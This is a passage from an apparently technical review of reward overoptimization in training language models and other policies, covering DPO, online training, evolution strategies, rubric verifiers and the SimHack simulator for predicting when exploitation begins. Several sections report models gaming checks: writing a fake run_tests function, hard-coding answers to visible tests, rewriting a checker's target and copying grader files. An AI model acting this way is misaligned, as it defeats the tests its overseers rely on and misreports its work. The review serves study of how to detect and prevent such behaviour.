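Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the human comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods: DPO (direct preference optimization), IPO and SLiC.

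These methods run the formula for the tilted policy backwards. If a policy is the reference policy tilted by a reward r with penalty weight β, then r equals β · ln(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. The policy's own probabilities therefore imply a reward. For each pair of responses, training looks at

x = β · [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))],

where w is the response people preferred and l is the one they rejected. DPO's loss keeps falling as x grows, so it never stops pushing the two apart. SLiC stops pushing when x reaches 1. IPO penalises any distance from 1 in either direction, so with β = 0.1 it aims for a difference of 10 between the two log ratios.

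Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of the KL penalty weight β for each. The true objective was the win rate, the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the ones in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, even though there was no separate reward model to exploit. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. IPO ended at a lower KL than DPO and SLiC for the same β and was less prone to overoptimization. A penalty weight tuned for one loss therefore allows a different KL under another.

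Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The good fit shows that the rise and fall is common to several kinds of training, but it is little evidence of whether these algorithms behave more like PPO or best-of-n. Even if the algorithms share a formula, their different coefficients put the peaks at different KL values.

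A proxy-score budget is also harder to define here. The obvious substitutes are the training loss and how accurately the implied reward ranks pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between either of these and the win rate among models of the same size.

### The same loss with different samples

Rafailov and colleagues' methods learn offline, from a fixed set of responses, whereas online methods keep sampling new responses from the policy during training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using the same loss, IPO, and changes only where the responses come from.

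They followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human raters and relabelled four public datasets, on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. In the offline version, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online version, they first trained a proxy of the same size on those pairs, then used it to judge pairs of responses that the policy produced during training. The true objective was how often the large preference model preferred the policy's responses to those of a fixed baseline.

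Both versions improved and then got worse as KL grew. At the same KL, the online version generally had the higher win rate, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Its advantage was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. The online version's advantage is probably larger than this comparison shows, because Tang and colleagues used one group of settings for online training but pooled the offline results from many combinations of learning rate, penalty and training length.

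In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues trained online and offline on the same data. They saved every pair that an online run generated, along with the proxy's preference labels. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from hardware rounding differences. When they shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline, most of the online advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, general chat, shuffled training came close to the online result. So two runs can have the same loss, starting policy and examples, and still reach different true scores at the same KL because the examples arrive in a different order. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses only have to be close to what the current policy would write.

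The quality of the offline responses was not the main problem either. Tang and colleagues generated a new dataset from policies that had finished online training and had very high win rates, but offline training on it barely improved on the starting policy. Using a different type of loss or a larger policy also did not close the gap.

One explanation is that offline training controls the policy only on responses in the dataset. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, even the preferred responses in the original data became less likely during training, so other responses, which people may never have compared, must have become more likely. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes that offline methods overoptimize more readily because they constrain the policy on old responses and not on those it currently produces. On this view,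 offline training increases KL partly through changes that nothing in the data rewards.

During online training, the proxy became less accurate as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data, which Tang and colleagues think partly explains the later decline. This evidence suggests that a developer who moved from offline to online training at a fixed KL would usually get a better policy. But a peak measured offline would be a poor guide to where online training should stop.

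### Offline training followed by online training

Developers can also train offline first and then continue online, in which case the offline stage determines the reference policy for the online one. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious offline stage, with a heavy penalty on moving away from the original model, makes the online stage less safe.

One experiment used a 14-billion-parameter model trained with DPO at three penalty weights. Each resulting model was then optimized online against the average score of three small reward models. The true objective was accuracy on school mathematics problems. To measure damage, the proxy and true scores were each divided by their starting values, and the amount by which the proxy exceeded the true score was summed over the online run. The total was 31.1 for the lowest penalty, 43.0 for the middle and 145.8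 for the highest.

This is weak evidence. With three conditions, a random ordering would match the order of the penalties one time in six. The weight of the KL penalty in the online stage also depended on the offline penalty, so the conditions differed in both stages. The measure is fragile too, because it excludes every moment when the gap is negative, which was most of the training. In the run with the lowest penalty, the gap reached about −3 million, possibly because it was divided by a starting score close to zero.

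The proposed mechanism has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a heavier penalty makes the policy's responses less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve and pushes it towards responses that the reward models score wrongly. But the measured variety was almost identical in all three conditions, and the derivation in their appendix implies that a heavier penalty should increase it. The study is a reason to measure again after changing the offline stage, but it doesn't justify preferring a lighter penalty.

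### Evolution strategies and GRPO

Unlike PPO, GRPO and online IPO, evolution strategies don't use gradients. At each step, the algorithm makes copies of the model, adds a different random change to each copy's parameters, and scores the copies' responses. It then moves the original model towards the changes that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) applied this method to all the parameters of language models, with as few as 30 copies per step.

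Evolution strategies were by some measures stronger than PPO and GRPO. On arithmetic puzzles, they raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. They usually needed less than a fifth as many scored samples to match the other two. A sample budget measured with GRPO would therefore allow evolution strategies to optimize the proxy much further.

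Qiu and colleagues looked for exploits separately by training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the shortest correct answer was "Red", any three characters would earn the full reward. The table gives averages over four runs per setting after 1,000 iterations, excluding runs in which the model exploited the reward.

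| Method | Setting | Mean reward | Mean KL | Exploits observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No KL penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | Penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | Penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | Penalty weight 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies | Noise scale 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies | Noise scale 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

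The exploits were short strings of meaningless symbols. GRPO sometimes produced them when its penalty was weak or absent. Evolution strategies, run without a penalty, reached rewards at least as high and produced none. So a high proxy score did not reliably indicate exploitation in this test.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they have tested. GRPO samples each token at random, which gives it many chances to come across a single rewarding symbol. Evolution strategies reward a region of parameter space because the copies of the model all differ slightly, so an exploit that works only with very particular parameters would lower the average. The evidence is also thin, because if evolution strategies produced exploits in 31% of runs, eight clean runs in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The averages also leave out the exploiting runs, so we cannot tell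 from them at what KL GRPO began to exploit the reward.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared the same two methods on four other tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter model: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. When they trained on each task separately, evolution strategies gave results within about 7 percentage points of GRPO's after 100 steps and did better on three of the four tasks. They then trained on the tasks one after another and measured how far the parameters had moved from the original model.

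| After training on | Distance, evolution strategies | Distance, GRPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 87.28 | 1.00 | 87 |
| Mathematics | 122.76 | 1.15 | 107 |
| Chemistry | 149.99 | 1.65 | 91 |
| Reading comprehension | 173.00 | 1.84 | 94 |

Almost all of the longer distance is random drift. Most directions in parameter space hardly affect the reward, so the algorithm's updates along them are averaged noise. Hoy and colleagues show that the squared distance should then be about α²Td/N, where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of parameters and N the number of copies. This formula does not depend on the task or on what the model learned. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the predicted distance is 86.6 and the measured distance is 87.28. After 400 steps, the prediction is 173.2 and the measurement is 173.00.

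A budget on parameter distance therefore does not carry over between these two methods. By the same formula, a single step of evolution strategies covers a distance of 8.7, more than four times what GRPO covered over all four tasks. When Hoy and colleagues moved the model further along GRPO's direction than GRPO had, accuracy soon dropped, so a limit of 87 taken from evolution strategies would not protect a GRPO run either.

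Results for KL were mixed and depended on which prompts Hoy and colleagues used to measure it. The next table gives the median over three runs after training on the arithmetic puzzles alone.

| Prompts used to measure KL | Evolution strategies (nats) | GRPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 0.200 | 0.381 |
| Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| Chemistry | 0.137 | 0.012 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.135 | 0.051 |

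On the training task, evolution strategies had moved about half as far as GRPO, in line with Qiu and colleagues' result. On chemistry questions, they had moved about eleven times as far. Developers usually compute KL on training prompts, so they would not detect this larger movement. Over the whole sequence, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 3.7 points with evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

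KL varied greatly between runs. After the chemistry stage, KL on chemistry questions ranged from 0.1 to 3.1 nats with evolution strategies and from 0.1 to 3.7 nats with GRPO. In a single run on a different model, the two methods had almost the same KL on the puzzles after the first stage, and GRPO had the larger KL on chemistry and reading comprehension. These experiments compare accuracy and forgetting, so they are more relevant to the choice of unit than to when exploitation begins.

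None of these comparisons changes only the rule that converts a gradient into a parameter update, such as SGD (plain stochastic gradient descent), AdamW or Muon. Hoy and colleagues used AdamW for GRPO, but evolution strategies differ from GRPO in much more than the update rule. The rule could certainly affect a step budget, because Adam and its variants divide each gradient by its recent typical size. Doubling every proxy score therefore hardly changes their steps, whereas it would double the steps of SGD with no other rescaling. Testing whether the rule also affects how much a policy exploits its proxy at a given KL would take runs that vary the rule but keep the same algorithm, proxy and reference policy.

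### Three optimizers searching for molecules

Drug designers face a similar problem when they search for molecules that a learned model predicts will be active against a disease target. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) gave the same learned score to three very different optimizers: a neural network that writes molecules as text strings, a genetic algorithm that recombines molecular structures, and a swarm method in which many candidates search together.

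*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes and repeats Renz and colleagues' experiment. Renz and colleagues split each of three small datasets in half and trained three classifiers to predict activity. The optimizers maximized the first classifier's score. The second classifier was trained on the same half of the data as the first but with a different random seed, and the third was trained on the other half. If a molecule's high score reflected real activity, these two control classifiers should have rated it highly too.

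The first classifier's score rose throughout the search. The control scores ended much lower on average and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimizers were exploiting quirks of one classifier, and recommended stopping when the control scores stop rising. This rule sets a new stopping point for each run, so it does not rely on a number measured with another optimizer. But it requires developers to hold back a large part of the data, and it cannot detect errors that all the classifiers share.

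Langevin and colleagues objected that the classifiers might have disagreed from the start. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical relatives of those molecules, and compared the classifiers' scores on them without any optimization. For one target, the molecules that the first classifier rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, received less than 0.2 from the classifier trained on the other half of the data. An optimizer that found more molecules of the same kind would widen the gap between the classifiers' scores without exploiting anything new. The control scores during the searches stayed within the range expected from this initial disagreement. When they built two new tasks on which the classifiers agreed better, the failure did not appear.

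They do not claim to have ruled out exploitation, and they note that molecules from such searches are often unstable or impossible to make. But if the classifiers' initial disagreement accounts for the gap, a developer could have predicted much of it before running any of the three optimizers, by comparing the classifiers on molecules outside their training data.

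## Experiments with policies of different capability

Developers who reuse a stopping budget often keep the algorithm and the proxy and change only the model. The new model may have more parameters, more precise actions or better information. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the budget then has to change too.

### Nine flawed rewards in four environments

Pan and colleagues built four simulated environments and wrote nine flawed proxies for their true objectives. In the traffic environment, a policy drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, and the true objective is short commutes with little acceleration. In the pandemic environment, the policy tightens or relaxes social distancing, and the true objective balances health, the economy and political cost. The other two are insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes and Riverraid, an Atari game in which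 the player flies a plane along a river. Within each environment, the researchers kept the algorithm fixed and trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
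| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | No | No |
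| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The highway merge is the clearest example of a sudden change. When the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge a car from a slip road onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road. Suppose 20 highway cars would travel at 30 metres per second if nobody merged, and all 21 cars would travel at 27 if the car merged. The average speed is then 27 with the merge and 600/21, or 28.6, without it, so the proxy improves although one car never arrives. With only five cars on the highway and the same speeds, the average without the merge would be 25, so stopping the car would lower the average.

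In the pandemic environment, larger networks tightened restrictions before hospitals showed signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but caused political damage that the proxy left out. In the glucose environment, behavior changed more gradually. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. A patient with good insurance might prefer that treatment, so whether the true reward fell depends on whose objective defines it.

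A sudden change is a problem for anyone who calibrates on small models. Below the critical size, the highway policy merges normally, and the true reward shows no trend from which to predict the drop at larger sizes.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether they could detect harmful policies by their distance from a trusted one, which is close to asking whether a divergence budget would have excluded them. They took a small or medium network with acceptable behaviour as the trusted policy and compared its action probabilities with those of other networks, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. For the speed proxy, a harmful policy had a larger average divergence than an acceptable one in only 52.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 45.2% for the pandemic proxy that ignored political cost, and between 75% and 89% in the three other cases they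 tested. Each case included only 10 to 23 policies, but a limit on this divergence would clearly have been a poor safeguard in the first two.

### Longer training, finer actions and better observations

Pan and colleagues then varied other sources of capability. They trained a Riverraid policy for longer on a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, and the true reward rose and then fell. The table lists this flaw as harmless for larger networks, so whether a proxy fails can depend on how the policy was made more capable.

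In the traffic environment, when the policy could choose accelerations more finely, the proxy score stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. In the pandemic environment, more accurate observations of infections also left the proxy score about the same and slightly lowered the true reward. A budget on the proxy score would not have detected either decline.

These experiments are good evidence that a training procedure can be acceptable for a weak policy and harmful for a stronger one. They are less informative about where to stop training, because Pan and colleagues compare network sizes and do not report where the true reward peaked in each run. The policies also started untrained, so there was no competent reference policy from which to measure KL.

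### Two language models and the same reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the peak in experiments that used a gold reward model as the true objective. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a 12-million-parameter proxy in one comparison and a 3-billion-parameter proxy in the other. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more.

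The larger policy had moved less in KL after the same number of steps. A step budget measured on the smaller policy would therefore have stopped the larger one somewhat early, which is safer than stopping it late.

Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to peak sooner. They suggest that training against a reward model is like updating a prior belief, where the starting policy is the prior and extra parameters only make it a more accurate model of the human demonstrations. They did not test this explanation. They also note that they could have missed a trend because they used only two policy sizes.

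### Rubrics at three model sizes

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared policies of three sizes on a newer kind of proxy, a rubric score. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to one prompt, such as naming a particular warning sign in reply to a medical question. A language model called the verifier checks the answer against each criterion, and the proxy is the weighted share of criteria that the verifier accepts as met.

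The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts, using GRPO with the same settings and a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini. The true objective was the consensus score of three stronger judges from different companies, using the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly accepted criteria that all three judges rejected. This share started near 39% at every model size and rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training.

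Replacing the verifier had a far larger effect than changing the policy's size. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a stronger verifier, the share of wrongly accepted criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

The best number of steps still varied. The judges' score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one. The largest model's run ended at step 400, so its peak may lie later. A budget of 200 steps would have suited the middle model but stopped the largest at most halfway to its peak. Each size had only one run, so some of the variation may be chance.

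### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that sets the stopping point separately for each run and needs no outside judges. They call it the **self-internalization gap**. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute the average log probability per token of those answers under the same policy, once with the rubric in its instructions and once without:

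gap = log probability without the rubric − log probability with the rubric.

If the averages are −1.3 and −1.0, for example, the gap is −0.3. Its expected value is never above zero, and its size estimates a KL divergence per token between the policy's behaviour with the rubric and without it. As the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it, the gap moves towards zero. If training then starts rewarding the verifier's mistakes, the policy can drift away from those answers, and the gap widens again. The developer stops training where the gap is closest to zero.

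This method needs the answers written with the rubric to remain good throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this on the 7-billion-parameter model, and the judges' scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83.

The signal picked the right checkpoint for the two smaller models and one 75 steps too early for the largest. Stopping there would have left the consensus score at most 0.13% below its best at any size, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the verifier's highest score. Both gaps are small because the judges' score mostly levelled off after its peak, so these runs are an easy test of any stopping rule.

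The signal also cannot detect flaws in the rubric, because the answers it uses as a standard follow the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found such flaws even with the strong verifier. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. If the true objective is overall answer quality, a stopping point that is nearly perfect by the rubric may be much too late.

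### An earlier peak in larger policies

With a different proxy, the best number of steps fell sharply as the policy grew. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. The proxy was a 4-billion-parameter language model that picked the better of two stories written by the current policy. The true objective was the verdict of a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes.

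The researchers tried two versions of the small judge, one that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and one that gave only the verdict. With the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the recorded training, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. With the verdict-only judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 420 and the 8-billion one at step 450. A 400-step budget would therefore have worked well for the largest policy with the verdict-only judge but run far past its peak with the reasoning judge.

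The reasoning judge agreed with the large judge more often on human-written stories, yet it led to the early peak, so testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the problem.

Raychev and colleagues do not know why larger policies peaked earlier with the reasoning judge. The two small judges differed in training method as well as format, and the large judge gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured the small judge that did the same. The surviving KL records are too smoothed and incomplete to determine whether the peaks would have coincided when measured in nats.

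### Benchmarks of finished models

Some benchmarks compare models that companies have already trained. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features without adding requirements. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test required both in one query. The researchers measured exploitation as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones.

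All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models, as measured by a general-knowledge test, had smaller gaps. This appears to be the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found.

Zhao and colleagues provide only weak evidence about training budgets, because they did not train any models. The models came from different companies and differed in data, algorithms and safety training as well as capability, and their training did not stop at a common number of steps or nats of divergence. The gap also includes failures that may not be exploitation. In most failures, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together, as a less skilled programmer might while trying to do the task properly.

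The benchmark does contain a clear case of overoptimization within a single search. One agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. The search kept this program because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones. More generally, further search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores.

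*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on longer tasks that offered shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. The models took these shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs. The correlation between a model's success rate and its shortcut rate was only about 0.26. Two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model had success rates of 77.8% and 81.2%, but shortcut rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. The second was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. When finished models are compared, an effect of later training can therefore easily look like an effect of capability.

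### Why the experiments disagree

The studies may disagree partly because they tested different ranges of policy size. Pan and colleagues' networks differed in size by a factor of at least 100, while Gao and colleagues' policies differed by a factor of only 5 and Mahmoud and colleagues' by 4.6. A critical size could easily lie outside the two narrower ranges. But Raychev and colleagues saw the peak move from step 320 to step 130 when the policy doubled in size, so a large shift does not require a wide range.

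Another explanation is that size matters when it lets a model use an exploit that a smaller one can't. The exploits in the rubric experiments were easy because the verifier often accepted answers that covered only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. A 7-billion-parameter model can write such answers as readily as a 32-billion-parameter one, which fits the nearly identical growth in wrongly accepted criteria. The explanation is less convincing for the highway merge, since stopping a car does not seem to require a large network. Pan and colleagues did not test why the small networks failed to learn it.

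*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Its models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, but they could also rewrite the problem or the program that checked the answer. Of the eight models the researchers trained with GRPO on this task, only two learned to cheat. One of them, with just 3 billion parameters, changed the target to match a sum it could do.

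They then fine-tuned the other models on example solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated in more than 80% of cases at their peak. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, but so did a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which almost never cheated. In another experiment, the researchers used only 2,000 examples but raised the share that involved cheating to between 5% and 20%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had stayed below 20% then cheated about 80% of the time, so it was evidently capable of the exploit. At 5%, it had seen just 100 cheating examples, fewer than the roughly 190 in the first set, which suggests that their share mattered more than their number. A higher share presumably made the model more likely to try the exploit, which gave training more chances to reinforce it.

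So the exploit's probability under the reference policy may be a better guide than the parameter count, though size can still affect that probability. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) noticed that larger models trained on a flawed coding proxy began to reason explicitly about the proxy and how to satisfy it. *SimHack* (2026) shows that the onset of exploitation also depends on the training recipe and on chance.

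A larger model may also be better at the real task, which reduces the advantage of cheating. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded survival without shooting. Larger networks steered more skilfully, so they survived longer without shooting and also raised their true score by passing more checkpoints. Thaman found the reverse with harder tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but lengthened honest work from a median of 12 tool calls to 23. The shortcut rate rose for all 13 models.

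Extending the earlier step-count example shows how skill and reach can have opposite effects. Suppose an exploit always passes a test suite, while an honest attempt passes with fixed probability p. With the natural policy gradient and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the exploit's odds by e^(0.1(1 − p)).

| Honest pass rate | Exploit's starting probability | Onset (step) | KL at onset (nats) |
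|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 115 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 921 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 1 in 100 | 57 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 460 | 1.6 |

The strong model in the last row reaches onset after four times as many steps as the weak model in the first row, but at less than half the KL. A budget of 100 steps, tested on the weak model, would stop the strong one well before onset, but a budget of 3 nats tested the same way would not stop it in time. If the strong model were more likely to try the exploit but no better at the task, as in the third row, neither budget would stop it before onset.

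In real training, the honest pass rate would rise and eventually level off. The advantage of cheating would shrink only while the rate was rising. Khalifa and colleagues saw some models start cheating after their honest performance levelled off, and others stop producing correct solutions they had already learned.

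## Experiments that predict when exploitation begins

If developers could forecast when a run will begin to exploit its proxy, they would not have to borrow a step budget from a different run. Such a forecast would be available before training starts, whereas the self-internalization gap is computed during training. In *SimHack*, Junwei Deng, Alex Bie and Natalia Ponomareva measure the onset of exploitation under 33 training recipes and try to predict it for recipes outside the simulator's training data. A recipe is a choice of starting model, prompts, prompt order and settings such as the learning rate.

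### Two loopholes in a coding task

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. A response earned half a point if its code compiled, and three more points if it passed either the full set of tests or a weaker check with a loophole.

In one version of the task, the prompt says that a function called run_tests will evaluate the solution, but never shows that function. If the model writes its own run_tests, the weaker check uses it, so the model can get any code to pass by writing a run_tests that tests nothing. In the other version, the prompt asks for very simple code that passes the examples shown, and the weaker check uses only those examples. The model can pass by copying the example answers into its code instead of solving the problem.

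A program labels every response as correct, an exploit or other. For the first loophole, "exploit" also covers failed attempts and correct code that comes with a rigged test function. For the second, it covers only code that passes every example and fails every other test. Onset again means the step at which exploits reach half of the sampled responses. If a run never reaches that share, the researchers record its last step as the onset.

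The data come from 325 GRPO runs, 305 of them with the first loophole, and include more than 19 million responses. By default, each step sampled 16 responses to each of 16 prompts.

Exploitation can begin well after performance on the true objective has peaked. Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, but exploits did not appear in a quarter of responses until about step 164. By the end of training, the pass rate had fallen to 12%. A developer who stopped just before step 164 would have lost some of the benefit of training.

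### What moved the onset

*SimHack* found that the share of exploits before training did not determine when they took over. Exploits could take over much later in a policy that used them more often at the start than in one that rarely did.

The same starting policy also reached onset at very different steps under different recipes. Sampling more responses per prompt could make onset earlier, probably because rare exploits turn up sooner. If an exploit occurs once in 1,000 responses, a step with 256 responses has a 23% chance of including one, and a step with 1,024 has a 64% chance.

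The order of the prompts strongly affected when exploitation began. Starting with the problems that the policy already solved most often led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers also designed new orders and used their simulator to choose four of them. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these four than with four ordinary orders, and the models' rate of correct, exploit-free answers before onset was slightly higher. The prompts and the algorithm were the same throughout. A developer who measured onset with one of these four orders and then shuffled the prompts could therefore train for about twice as long as it takes exploitation to begin with the shuffled prompts.

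The onset of exploitation varied even when only the random seed changed. The researchers ran eight recipes ten times each on the larger model, repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half, and used the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other. These predictions were off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the recipe that began with the least exploit-prone prompts. A step budget based on five runs can therefore be badly wrong even for the same optimizer.

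### A simulator of training

For each prompt, the simulator tracks only three probabilities: that the model answers correctly, that it exploits the loophole, and that it does something else. It does not use the network's parameters. The researchers estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the target model many times on every prompt before training.

The simulator then runs the recipe step by step. At each step, it samples outcomes for the scheduled prompts from their current probabilities. It compares each outcome's reward with the average for the same prompt, as GRPO does, and uses the results to update the probabilities for all prompts, including those outside the batch.

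The update works on log odds. Let Δ be the amount by which training has so far raised the log odds of an exploit on one prompt, relative to the "something else" category. Leaving out a smoothing term, the next step adds

ρ · (AΔ + b),

where ρ depends on the learning rate. The amplifying term AΔ strengthens or weakens a change that is already under way. The spreading term b carries changes from one prompt to another, so a rewarded exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on the rest. Suppose ρ = 1, A = 0.05 and b = 0.02. A prompt that training has not yet affected gains 0.02 in log odds, while a prompt with Δ = 2 gains 0.12. Both A and b depend on the outcomes drawn at that step, so repeated simulations of one recipe produce a range of onsets.

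The researchers fitted the simulator by adjusting the quantities behind A and b until the predicted probabilities matched the behaviour in real runs as closely as possible. For the main test, they used ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe. They then simulated 100 runs of the larger model under each of the eight recipes.

The fitted spreading terms suggest one reason the starting rate is a poor guide. With the second loophole, the exploits that spread most were programs with answers hard-coded for particular inputs. At the start, these were much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the examples, but they eventually dominated training.

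### How well the simulator carried over

The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3% on average, while predictions from five real runs of the target recipe were off by 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. A step count measured on the smaller model could not have matched this, because a single number cannot fit recipes with different onsets. The fitted description of how exploits grow did partly carry over.

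The comparison probably makes the simulator look somewhat better than it is. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, most likely because no run reached onset and all of them were assigned the same final step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator may also have been lucky. Even a prediction equal to a recipe's true median onset would miss the median of five new runs, because runs vary. If that variation is roughly normal, the 23.5% figure implies an error of about 17% for such a prediction, which is larger than the simulator's error.

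The earliest onsets matter more than the median when setting a stopping budget. The researchers also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset, penalising overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates. The simulator's predictions were barely better than those from five real runs, with a loss of 7.9% against 8.3%. For the recipe with 32 responses per prompt, the simulator did much worse than the real runs, with a loss of 14.4% against 3.8%.

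The simulator takes little compute to use. The ten small-model runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model. But its quantities are fitted separately for each prompt, so it cannot handle a new prompt without new reference runs. The target recipes also used the same algorithm, model family and loophole as the reference runs. A developer who switched from GRPO to another algorithm would have to adapt the simulator's update and test it again. The experiments measure onset only in steps, so they do not show whether a KL budget would have carried over better.

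### Starting rates and task difficulty

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simpler setting in which the starting rate better predicted when exploitation began. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the reward included a hidden bonus for using a particular word, which differed between runs. The last column of the table gives the predicted onset, assuming the log odds of the word rose by 0.23 per step, the rate that fits the two most common words shown.

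| Rewarded word | Share of stories at the start | Actual onset (step) | Onset at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 |

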